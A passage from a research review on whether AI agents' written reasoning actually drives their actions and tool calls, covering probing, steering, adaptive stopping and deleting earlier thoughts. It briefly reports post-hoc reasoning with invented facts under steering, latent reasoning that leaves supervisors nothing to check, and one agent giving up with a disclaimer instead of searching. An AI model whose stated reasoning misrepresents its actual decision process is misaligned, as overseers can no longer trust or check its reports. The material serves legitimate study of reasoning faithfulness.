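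However, the added sentence names a move without giving a reason for it, so the model may have just copied the last answer it read. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested for this kind of copying by giving models arithmetic solutions that were correct except for the final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. The maze result may therefore hold only for smaller models. The transplanted reasoning is better evidence that content matters, especially where the excerpt ends before any conclusion.

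### Changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also edited the model's activations at roughly the last 12 tokens before the forced answer. They could predict fairly well from these activations how decided the model was. But pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random push of the same size. Even replacing all of one layer's activations at those tokens with those from a decision where the model preferred a different move produced the intended change in only 20.8% of cases.

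Text can affect the choice only through activations, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the text controls the choice and the activations don't. New text changes the activations in every layer and at many positions, while after an edit to one layer the model can still use the grid and its earlier reasoning. In preliminary tests on the same model, Arghal and colleagues could change the distribution of moves only by replacing activations in all layers at once. A classifier can thus find information about a choice in a place where editing the activations has little effect on that choice.

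### Answers that exist before the reasoning

In some other tasks, the answer can be predicted much earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained classifiers to predict the answers of five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models to yes-or-no questions, using the models' activations just before they began to reason. They measured how often a classifier scored a case ending in "yes" above one ending in "no", where guessing gives 0.5. The result was at least 0.988 for every model on questions such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. Esakkiraja and colleagues found similarly early signals for tool calls.

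Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was reasoning. Many answers flipped, and the written reasoning sometimes included invented facts to support the new answer. In one example, a model that had previously answered correctly wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

But an early answer can still change if the reasoning that follows points to a different one. When the researchers replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with three dots, only 2% to 14% of the answers changed, depending on the model. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, 52% to 78% changed.

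The maze model, gpt-oss-20b, seems less likely to decide in advance. Cox and colleagues' classifiers did considerably worse on it for every task except the anachronisms, and steering its activations had a negligible effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model rely more on the text it generates, but one such model is weak evidence for this.

How early a model's answer can be predicted also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b partway through their reasoning: a classifier on the activations, forcing the model to answer at that point, and another language model that read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the first two were accurate almost from the start, while the third was accurate only once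 the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually, at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The maze resembles the harder questions in this respect.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that gpt-oss-20b settled on answers to mathematics, logic and science questions 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the dataset. This is close to the median in the maze. However, a single sentence typically produced most of the rise in confidence, whereas Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual process. Part of the difference may come from the analysis. Averaging over many decisions that settle suddenly at different points also produces a smooth curve, and Scalena and colleagues kept only cases where reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence. Still, the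 six switches per decision suggest that the model wavered more in the maze.

A model that settles on a choice early may be reasoning poorly as well as wasting tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that chains of thought contain more errors when the model commits to an answer before finishing them.

### Stopping when the choice has settled

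If an agent's choice settles early, a developer could cut the reasoning short and save money. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found that its answer changed in only 32% of queries. The model wrote an average of about 760 more tokens after its answer last changed.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, tested this on complete tasks, including the WebShop purchases from the ReAct experiments. They forced an action every 16 tokens and trained a small program to recognise when the reasoning so far was enough to produce the same action as the full reasoning. With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent succeeded in 43.0% of purchases with full reasoning and 13.2% with none. When the program decided when to stop reasoning, the agent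 succeeded in 42.8% and used 42% fewer reasoning tokens.

Stopping at a fixed limit of about 175 tokens per decision worked less well, with a success rate of 35.0%, partly because decisions need different amounts of reasoning and partly because the agent's preference can get worse before it recovers. In one decision, the agent was looking for a hoodie in a colour called cotton candy. If stopped after 224 tokens, it would have opened a promising product, but after 352 or 448 it would have moved on to the next page of results. After the full 2,271 tokens, it opened that same product.

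## Deciding whether to call a tool

An agent can often either answer a question from memory or call a tool, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program. A needless call wastes time and money, and skipping a needed one can lead to a wrong answer. In the experiments so far, reasoning mostly makes agents call tools less often, but they also skip some calls they need.

### When a call is needed

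In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 15 kinds of short task, each with suitable tools and three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one to give a fact about an invented organisation that appears only in the tool's documents. Other tasks involve arithmetic or predicting what code will print.

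Each model had to answer every task without tools. If it failed a task, that task counted as needing a tool for that model. On average, the models solved 69% of the easy tasks unaided and 16% of the hard ones.

A weak model can need a tool even for an easy task. Sun and colleagues give Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on 750 easy tasks as an example of overuse, but this model could solve only about 37% of easy tasks without tools. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example because it made 1,482 calls on the same tasks and could solve about three quarters of them without tools.

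They then varied the prompt. In one version, they told the model that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. In another, they told it to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. The table gives accuracy in per cent and total calls over 2,250 tasks.

| | Neutral prompt | "Tools are expensive" | Reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 (2,118) | 70.7 (484) | 83.4 (1,024) |
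| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 (2,211) | 77.3 (1,020) | 92.0 (1,589) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 (3,708) | 81.4 (2,868) | 31.2 (2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 (4,377) | 84.2 (3,431) | 47.9 (0) |

Warning the smaller Qwen models about the cost of tool calls made them drop necessary calls along with needless ones. With the same warning, the Llama models made fewer calls and became slightly more accurate, while Qwen3-32B lost less than a point of accuracy. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little.

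Reasoning before deciding whether to call a tool made Qwen3-14B more selective, with 28% fewer calls and a loss of only 1.7 points of accuracy. It badly hurt the Llama models, because they wrote that they would use a tool and then never produced a valid call. This was probably a formatting failure, like GPT-4o's score of zero in the household games, rather than a gap between knowing and doing.

When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned before deciding whether to call a tool, its accuracy on tasks with three dependent steps rose from 21.2% to 55.7%, while its tool calls fell from 1,180 to 345. Sun and colleagues, who report these results, describe reasoning about the need for tools as largely superficial, which is too strong even for the models they tested.

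### If the decision comes before the thought

Sun and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a task needed a tool. It used the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

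The wording of the tasks may explain part of this. Hard tasks contain enormous numbers or invented names, so a classifier that saw only the text might also do well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such cues. Without retraining, the original classifier scored between 67% and 80% on six collections of ordinary search questions, so some of what it learned carries over, but less than the headline figures suggest.

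If a model had decided on a call before writing its thought, the call would fail the strictest criterion for a reasoning-based action. The thought would not explain why the model calls tools, and a developer could remove it without changing what the agent does.

Esakkiraja and colleagues' classifier is relevant here because it predicted whether the model would call the tool. Sun and colleagues' classifier instead predicts whether the model would fail without the tool, which depends on the task and the model's ability. The model's own decision may well differ from that prediction. Sun and colleagues' proposed method works only because the two differ, since following the classifier would otherwise change nothing.

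The method, Probe&Prefill, uses the classifier to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the classifier's score is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite. With a threshold of 0.3, Qwen3-14B reached 94.1% accuracy with 1,509 calls, a higher accuracy and fewer calls than with reasoning first. With a threshold of 0.5, the six models on average made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The average accuracy loss includes a loss of 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and a gain of 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

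Changing the threshold is also a rough swap test, because it changes which sentence the model receives while the tasks stay the same. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-14B's tool calls fell from 2,128 to 347. One sentence that the model hadn't written could reverse its decision, so the decision was evidently not fixed before the reply began. But the sentence contains no reason, so the model may treat it more like an instruction than like reasoning.

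The choice of sentence had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804 over the same range of thresholds. Most of its tasks must have received a different sentence as the threshold changed, because forcing the reply into the format of an answer or a call at the same thresholds moved the total number of calls from 3,609 to 366. But adding either sentence cut calls by about a third compared with the neutral prompt and raised accuracy from 83.1% to over 88%. For this model, the sentence seems to work much like a placebo thought.

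Sun and colleagues also tried the method on search questions with Qwen3-4B. On HotpotQA, it cut searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%, or seven more correct answers out of 250. But a prompt saying that tool use was mandatory cut searches to 367 without changing accuracy. They omit this result from their summary because they compare the method there only with the most accurate alternative.

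### Three ways that thinking does harm

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested native thinking in a system where an orchestrator plans the work and delegates it to three sub-agents, which search the web, run code and read files. They switched thinking on or off separately for the orchestrator and the sub-agents. The table shows accuracy in per cent with Qwen3-8B in every role.

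| Thinking in | GAIA (web and files) | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MuSiQue (multi-step lookup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No part | 12.7 | 20.0 | 42.4 | 11.0 |
| Sub-agents | 15.8 | 25.0 | 41.9 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator | 23.0 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 14.0 |
| All parts | 24.8 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 15.0 |

Thinking clearly helped overall, and nearly all of the benefit came from thinking in the orchestrator, which decides whether to call a tool. With thinking on, the orchestrator made 1.1 calls per question instead of 2.7, so the average time per question rose by only 0.6 seconds. Thinking in the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds. Żywot and colleagues write that it also worsened performance on GAIA, but in their figures performance improved from 12.7% to 15.8%.

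Some of the gain came from not using tools. When the orchestrator was thinking, it made no tool calls on the mathematics problems, and its calls on the science questions fell from 72 to 5. Skipping tools is sensible when the model can work out the answer itself, but it leads to errors when the model can't.

In one such error, the agent worked through a computational problem in its thought instead of running code, and reached a confident but wrong answer. When run without thinking, it used the code tool and got the answer right.

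In another case, thinking led to a worse search query. The model had a strong prior about part of the question and wrote a query to confirm it rather than to find the answer. Without thinking, it wrote a neutral query and succeeded with a single search. In an invented example, an agent that wrongly assumes a composer was born in Vienna might search for "composer born in Vienna early life" instead of the composer's birthplace.

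The agent can also give up before searching. One question asked for a one-word answer about a particular version of an online document. The agent reasoned that it could not access the document and returned a disclaimer without trying to search.

Żywot and colleagues give one example of each harm and don't say how common the harms are. The table suggests that they are rarer than the errors that thinking prevents. One such error occurred on a question about what a character says in a linked video. Without thinking, the agent called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it noticed the problem and found the line with one web search.

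Unlike the spoiled query, another query improved because of what the agent recalled. The question asked what type of model two studies of customer retention had in common. In its thought, the agent recalled that one of the researchers, Fader, was known for probabilistic models of customers, and it wrote a more specific query that found the answer. In both cases, the agent used a belief from the model's memory to write its query, which helped only if the belief led toward the answer.

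### Reasoning before each search for a tool

When there are thousands of tools, an agent has to find the right ones before it can call them. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to find tools in a library of about 16,000. The model can search the tools' documentation up to eight times, with five results per search, and then returns a list of tools. For example, the correct list for a family holiday in Thailand with scuba diving has one tool for finding dive sites and another for finding top-tier places to stay.

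They score the lists in two ways. Match is the share of requests for which the list is exactly right. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision P, the share of listed tools that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct tools that are on the list:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A list with only the dive-site tool has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is therefore 0.67, but it doesn't count as a match.

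Training Qwen3-4B to write a reasoning step before each search raised Match, the share of requests that got a perfect list, from 0.316 to 0.331, but lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.496. The gain in Match amounts to about a dozen of the 765 test requests and could be chance. The imperfect lists got worse on average. With Qwen2.5-7B, Match fell from 0.278 to 0.226 and F1 from 0.513 to 0.462.

In the Qwen3-4B result, all four overall scores for the version with reasoning match, to three decimal places, those listed for a different method tested on a library of 4,000 tools. One of the two rows may be a copying error.

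Dai and colleagues observed that the reasoning steps often just paraphrased the request, which would explain why they didn't help. Their training rewarded the model for finding and choosing the right tools, but not for the quality of its reasoning. In a separate test on three larger Qwen models without this training, native thinking lowered F1 every time. The largest drop was from 0.461 to 0.268, for Qwen3.6-27B. Dai and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can divert the search from what the user needs, much as happened with the spoiled query. A drop that large might also reflect replies that broke the required format.

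### Reasoning only where it pays

Since reasoning helps at some steps and wastes tokens or does harm at others, an agent could choose when to use it. Oh and Lee's program makes this choice while the model is reasoning, by stopping a thought once the action has settled. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it beforehand, by allowing either a short or a long thought for the next step. On one set of tasks, the limits are 128 and 1,024 tokens per thought, and 8,192 for the whole task.

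To learn when a long thought pays, they save the agent's situation partway through a task and complete the task from there twice, once with each limit at the saved step. Later steps follow the same policy in both runs. A small program called the controller learns to predict the differences in final quality and total cost, and then scores each new step:

U = Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H

Q is the predicted gain in quality from the long thought, and G is the predicted saving in total processing, which can be positive if the long thought prevents later repairs. The weight λ is small. O and H measure how much the long thought would strain the remaining budget, and the controller learns the penalty weights p₁ and p₂. The agent gets the long limit if U is at least zero.

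The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of PORA and the same agent using one limit throughout. In the memory tasks, the agent answers questions using information it has stored in one of three formats.

| | Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key-value | 155 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory, vector | 155 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory, summary | 155 | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
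| Programming | 126 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Customer service | 40 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

PORA's most convincing benefit is its efficiency. On programming, it used 50.6% fewer tokens than long reasoning at every step, and on mathematics it made 31.2% fewer requests to the model, with practically the same success rates. Long reasoning at every step still did better on the memory tasks with summaries.

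PORA's ten extra correct answers on vector memory are sensitive to its settings. Halving the learned prices lowered success from 81.3% to 72.9%, below the rate for always reasoning at length. Yan and colleagues also trained each memory controller on at most two dozen pairs of runs. Because even the short setting allows some reasoning, these results show when more reasoning is worthwhile, but not when an agent could act without any.

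Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, go further and remove the written thought from routine steps. The model instead computes four vectors and feeds them back into itself before acting. They first train the model to reproduce, with only these vectors, the actions it had taken after writing a thought. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to use the vectors instead of a written thought. The more often a run relies on vectors, the more reward it earns if it succeeds and the more it loses if it fails. The trained agents generated up to 43.6% fewer tokens on search questions and 84.6% fewer on tool-calling tasks, with similar or better accuracy.

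If four vectors are enough to reproduce an action, the model did not need the full written thought to choose it, at least after this training. But the vectors are not text, so on the steps where they save writing out a thought, a supervisor has no reasoning to check and an experimenter can't swap in a different written thought.

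## Long tasks in simulated worlds, software and science

Repairing software or cooking a simulated meal can take an agent dozens of steps, far more than most tool-calling questions. Reasoning has more uses in these tasks because the agent has to keep to a plan, notice when something has gone wrong and sometimes work with others. It is also harder to remove, because agents write plans into lists of subtasks, scratchpads, messages and files, and much of this reasoning may remain when an experimenter switches thinking off. Agents usually did worse with less reasoning, but two models got worse at simple movements when they thought first, and another did better on long tasks after the harness deleted its earlier thoughts.

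### Turning and walking

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated rooms to test models that accept images as well as text. At each turn, the agent sees the room from where it stands and chooses one movement and its size, such as "RotateLeft 30" to turn left 30 degrees. Many earlier tests offered commands such as "teleport to the desk", so the agent did not have to work out the movements itself.

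The researchers tested four skills separately, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 think before each action. The scores below, from their main comparison of 15 models, are success rates in per cent, except for perception, which is measured by F1.

| Skill | Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | List the visible objects and where they are | 80.5 | 79.6 | better |
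| Planning | Move objects, with the walking automated | 68.4 | 67.9 | better |
| Navigation | Get within a metre of a visible object | 41.7 | 53.5 | worse |
| Alignment | Turn until a visible object is in the centre of the view | 45.1 | 39.3 | worse |

Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning interferes with the intuitive execution of basic movements. More specifically, the models may calculate the wrong angle. The image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, so an object 160 pixels to the right of the centre is about 27 degrees to the right. A model that assumes a quarter of the width equals a quarter of the 90 degrees would turn only 22.5 degrees. Comparing the angles in the models' written reasoning with the correct ones would show whether this happens.

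Reasoning and precise movement don't seem to conflict in general. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons before it replies, had the highest success rates of all 15 models at both alignment (64.2%) and navigation (63.2%). GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored 7.5% and 50.0%, though the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

### Forty steps to a cheeseburger

A ReAct agent's thoughts, actions and observations form one long sequence, so a plan from the start of the task gets further away with every step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, designed a harness that keeps bringing the plan back. The model writes a thought T and an ordered list of subtasks s₀, s₁, …, s_m, and the agent attempts only s₀. If s₀ is a command that the environment accepts, the harness executes it. If not, the model breaks s₀ down into a list of its own, and so on. Once s₀ is complete, the harness adds the thought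 and the remaining subtasks to the end of the context C,

C ← C ∥ (T, s₁, …, s_m)

where ∥ means "followed by". The model then revises the list in view of what has happened.

GPT-4o was tested in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where slicing a vegetable takes three cuts. The table gives success rates in per cent, with one attempt per task.

| | Fewest steps needed | Actions only | ReAct | ReCAP |
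|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household games (ALFWorld) | 4–25 | 74 | 84 | 91 |
| Cooking, no waiting | 10–57 | 31 | 38 | 70 |
| Cooking, with waiting times | 21–82 | 8 | 24 | 53 |

ReAct's thoughts helped in all three environments, but ReCAP's nested plans helped much more in the kitchen. In one game, a ReAct agent wanted to cut an onion on a board that already had a lettuce on it. It repeatedly stacked the onion on the lettuce and took it off again. The ReCAP agent moved the lettuce to an empty table first. However, playing all 134 household games cost $118 with ReCAP and $38 with ReAct.

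Zhang and colleagues tested variations of the method on one recipe to find out which text mattered. The recipe, a cheeseburger with lettuce and tomato, takes at least 23 steps and about 40 on average.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80 |
| All earlier thoughts brought back, not only the latest | 70 |
| Subtask lists without thoughts | 60 |
| Earlier thoughts not brought back | 55 |
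| At most five levels of subtasks | 70 |
| At most four levels | 60 |
| At most three levels | 10 |
| At most two levels | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the version without thoughts as comparable to the full method, but conclude that performance drops significantly when the harness doesn't bring earlier thoughts back. These two versions scored 60% and 55%. If each had 20 runs, which would fit all the percentages, they differ by one successful run, and neither score is clearly below 80%. Of the changes, only the limits of two and three levels had an unmistakable effect.

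The version without thoughts did fairly well because it still reasoned in writing. It dropped the sentences in the "think" part of each reply but kept the subtask lists. A list such as "cook the patty, cut the lettuce, stack the burger" changes the agent's context but nothing in the kitchen, so it is effectively a thought. With at most two levels of subtasks, the model had little room to break the recipe down into commands, and it never finished the burger. These results suggest that the agent relied on detailed plans, while the commentary around them made little measurable difference. Only the actions-only scores in the main comparison show how an agent performs without any written reasoning.

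### Three agents in one world

Reasoning may also help agents coordinate, since each has to work out what its teammates will do. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) places three copies of a model in Alem, a survival game where they mine, craft, build and fight. Some targets require several agents to act in the same step, while others require one agent to start a job and another to finish it within a short time.

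At every step, the harness creates a new prompt with the rules, the last eight observations and actions, recent messages from teammates, and the agent's private scratchpad. The agent can therefore carry a plan to the next step only by writing it in the scratchpad or in a message. On the hardest setting, the researchers removed these channels one at a time. They also switched off Gemma 4 31B's reasoning and reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to the lowest available level. The table gives rewards for coordinated and other tasks as percentages of the maximum.

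| | Gemini, coordinated | Gemini, other | Gemma, coordinated | Gemma, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Reasoning reduced or off | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Losing messages reduced coordination most, but only the change in reasoning lowered all four scores. The samples are small, with 10 games per condition for Gemini and 20 for Gemma. Gemini's full coordination score has a 95% confidence interval of 13.5 to 21.5.

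Reducing the reasoning also changed what the agents wrote in their scratchpads and messages. Gemini's scratchpad sometimes contained plans with numbered turns, such as acting on turn 9, moving west on turn 10 and giving a teammate wood on turn 11. With minimal reasoning, the share of entries with such plans fell from 12.4% to 0.1%, and Gemini's average message shrank from 132 to 53 characters. Part of Gemini's loss in coordination may therefore come from poorer messages to the teammates who need them, rather than from weaker reasoning about its own next move.

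Gemma's scratchpad entries instead grew from 153 to 228 characters when reasoning was removed, and the share containing words like "will", "next" or "then" rose from 36.6% to 73.9%. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the scratchpad partly made up for the missing reasoning. If so, Gemma's scores understate how much it depends on planning in text. A better no-thought condition would remove both the reasoning and the scratchpad.

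High reasoning effort did not guarantee success on coordinated tasks. At its high setting, GPT-5.4 earned 4.2% of the reward for these tasks and 11.8% for the others, where only Gemini did better among the language models.

### Thinking between tool calls

Many current models reason natively at every step of a long task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, calls this interleaved thinking and writes a trajectory as

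τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T)

where r is reasoning, a is an action, usually a tool call, and o is the observation that comes back. This is ReAct's loop, with training in place of exemplars. The harness has to send each r back to the model along with the actions and observations, so that r₃, for instance, can build on r₁ and r₂.

Many developers' harnesses weren't keeping the model's earlier thinking, partly because a widely used programming interface had no way to return it. To persuade developers to keep it, MiniMax (2025) published M2's scores both with earlier thinking kept and with it deleted. The model wrote a new thought at each step in both conditions.

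| | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| Web and files (GAIA) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| Search (xBench) | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 87 | 64 |

The software gain is the smallest of the five in these figures, about 11 of the benchmark's 500 repairs, although the technical report describes the gains as particularly large in search and software engineering. MiniMax also trained M2 on trajectories with the thinking left in, so some of the loss may come from an unfamiliar prompt format rather than the missing content. MiniMax itself didn't keep everything in later tests on BrowseComp, where its harness discarded all earlier replies and tool results whenever the tokens used passed 30% of the maximum context.

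In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran 80 long tasks, 20 in each of four areas, and deleted the agent's reasoning after every step while keeping its actions and observations. The table shows the average reward out of 100.

| | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Office work | 78.9 | 82.0 |
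| Security | 44.2 | 67.4 |
| Web | 58.5 | 68.5 |
| Average | 62.7 | 71.8 |

The agent also used 63% fewer tokens. According to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, DeepSeek V4 Flash also keeps its earlier reasoning when it calls tools, so if an unfamiliar format did no harm here, it can't fully explain M2's results.

However, nearly two thirds of the average gain comes from the security tasks. Deleting just a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score by 20 points. Such a small cut is very unlikely to have removed much useless text, which suggests that something else was holding back the unmodified agent in these tasks. On the full set of 260 tasks, Wang and colleagues tested a more selective method that deletes the most predictable passages. It raised the average from 69.9 to 71.8, again because of security. Scores fell in the other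 three areas, including code, which dropped from 77.0 to 70.6.

Their smaller, controlled experiments are more informative. They restarted the agent from saved points in a task and scored how well it continued. It scored 0.872 with all its earlier reasoning and the same with only the latest thought. It scored 0.760 without the latest thought and 0.675 without any earlier reasoning. But once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning made no difference. In another test, they hid an error message the agent had already seen, and it ran the command again to get the message back.

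Wang and colleagues conclude that an earlier thought matters while it is the only record of something the agent has worked out. This would explain why M2 lost so little in software repair, where the results of its reasoning end up in files, and more in web search, where a list of rejected candidates may exist only in its thoughts. It also fits the file system experiment, where the history contained everything the agent needed to work out the locks. It doesn't explain why deletion helped DeepSeek with web tasks, though with only 20 tasks, that gain might be due to chance.

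### Starting from someone else's progress

An experimenter can give an agent a head start instead of deleting its reasoning. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, did this in simulated and real laboratory tasks with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Some tasks mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as training a program to predict the properties of materials. Others require it to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a solution to identify the metal ions in it.

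The researchers first ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed trajectories. They then started new runs with either the first one or two steps of a saved trajectory in the conversation, or all but the last one or two. They also replayed the tool calls from those steps so that the state of the laboratory matched the text.

In procedural tasks, agents given one or two steps from a successful run succeeded more often than agents starting from nothing. In identifying ions, working out the structure of molecules and planning chemical syntheses, success improved only when the agent received nearly the whole successful trajectory. Steps from failed runs made little difference.

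Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's ability matters more than its context. They may be right, but this experiment gives limited support. An agent that receives all but the last step of a successful run has little left to do, so its improvement is weak evidence about reasoning. The early steps of a hard task, such as requesting a first spectrum, may be ones that nearly every run gets right. If so, adding them would change nothing even for an agent that relies heavily on context. The transplant also combines thoughts, actions and results, so isolating the reasoning would require varying only the thoughts while keeping the replayed actions and results the same.

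They also fitted a statistical model, in which reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the choice of harness for 1.5%. These shares depend on what was compared: the three models differ greatly in ability, while the two harnesses, ReAct and structured tool calls, are much alike. The 1.5% is therefore not an estimate of how much thoughts contribute, or of the effect a very different harness could have.

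The contents of the trajectories point to a more basic weakness in how the agents use evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, labelled the steps. By its labels, the agent gathered evidence and then moved on without using it in 68% of trajectories, and revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%. The labels agreed well with those of human experts. However, they describe what the agent wrote, and a result can influence an action without appearing in the reasoning, as the video games did in GLM's choices. Even so, a supervisor has little reason to trust the conclusions of an agent that rarely mentions contrary results.

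### What training took over

In 2022, examples in the prompt showed the model how to format commands, write out its thoughts and follow a strategy. Developers now train most of this into the model. MiniMax collects trajectories that mix thinking with tool calls, keeps those that pass tests or other checks, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them, as Yao and colleagues had done on a small scale. MiniMax then uses reinforcement learning to reward completed tasks and well-structured reasoning, and to penalise badly formed tool calls.

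To generate examples of software development, MiniMax uses a long prompt, written by experts, that asks the model to write a specification before the code, keep a to-do list and test its own work. It then leaves out parts of that prompt when it trains on the examples, so the model learns to do these things without being asked. MiniMax calls this prompt distillation. It also varies the harness while generating examples, so that the model doesn't depend on one arrangement of tools.

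Zhang and colleagues still used an exemplar for the cooking tasks, giving GPT-4o a worked sandwich recipe. For software repair, they gave GPT-4.1 no examples, only a required reply format with fields for thoughts and subtasks. GPT-4.1 solved 44.8% of the problems this way, compared with 39.6% for a published ReAct-style agent using the same model.

The prompt still has to supply what the model can't know from training. In Alem, Gemma earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when its prompt explained the rules of the underlying game but not the rules for coordinating. It earned 8.8% when it also got the coordination rules and cues about particular targets during play. This difference was larger than the effect of switching off its reasoning. Developers can also change how much the model reasons and what it can see of its earlier reasoning without writing any instructions.

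Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent must discover by playing, show how much such a decision can matter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

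The previous version also showed this gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the other, at a cost of $19,000. Moving to the newer model with the standard harness added 7.6 points, while changing the older model's harness added 37.2. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the even older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

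This is strong evidence that the setup matters, and differences of about 30 and 37 points between harnesses don't fit well with the 1.5% that Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to theirs. It is weaker evidence that earlier thoughts matter, because the adapted harness both preserves the reasoning and compresses the conversation. The standard agent also has some memory, in the form of its own notes. Testing each change separately would show how much of the difference comes from keeping the reasoning. Testing whether the agent's moves depend on the content of that reasoning would be much harder for anyone outside OpenAI, because users can't read the preserved reasoning, let alone replace it.
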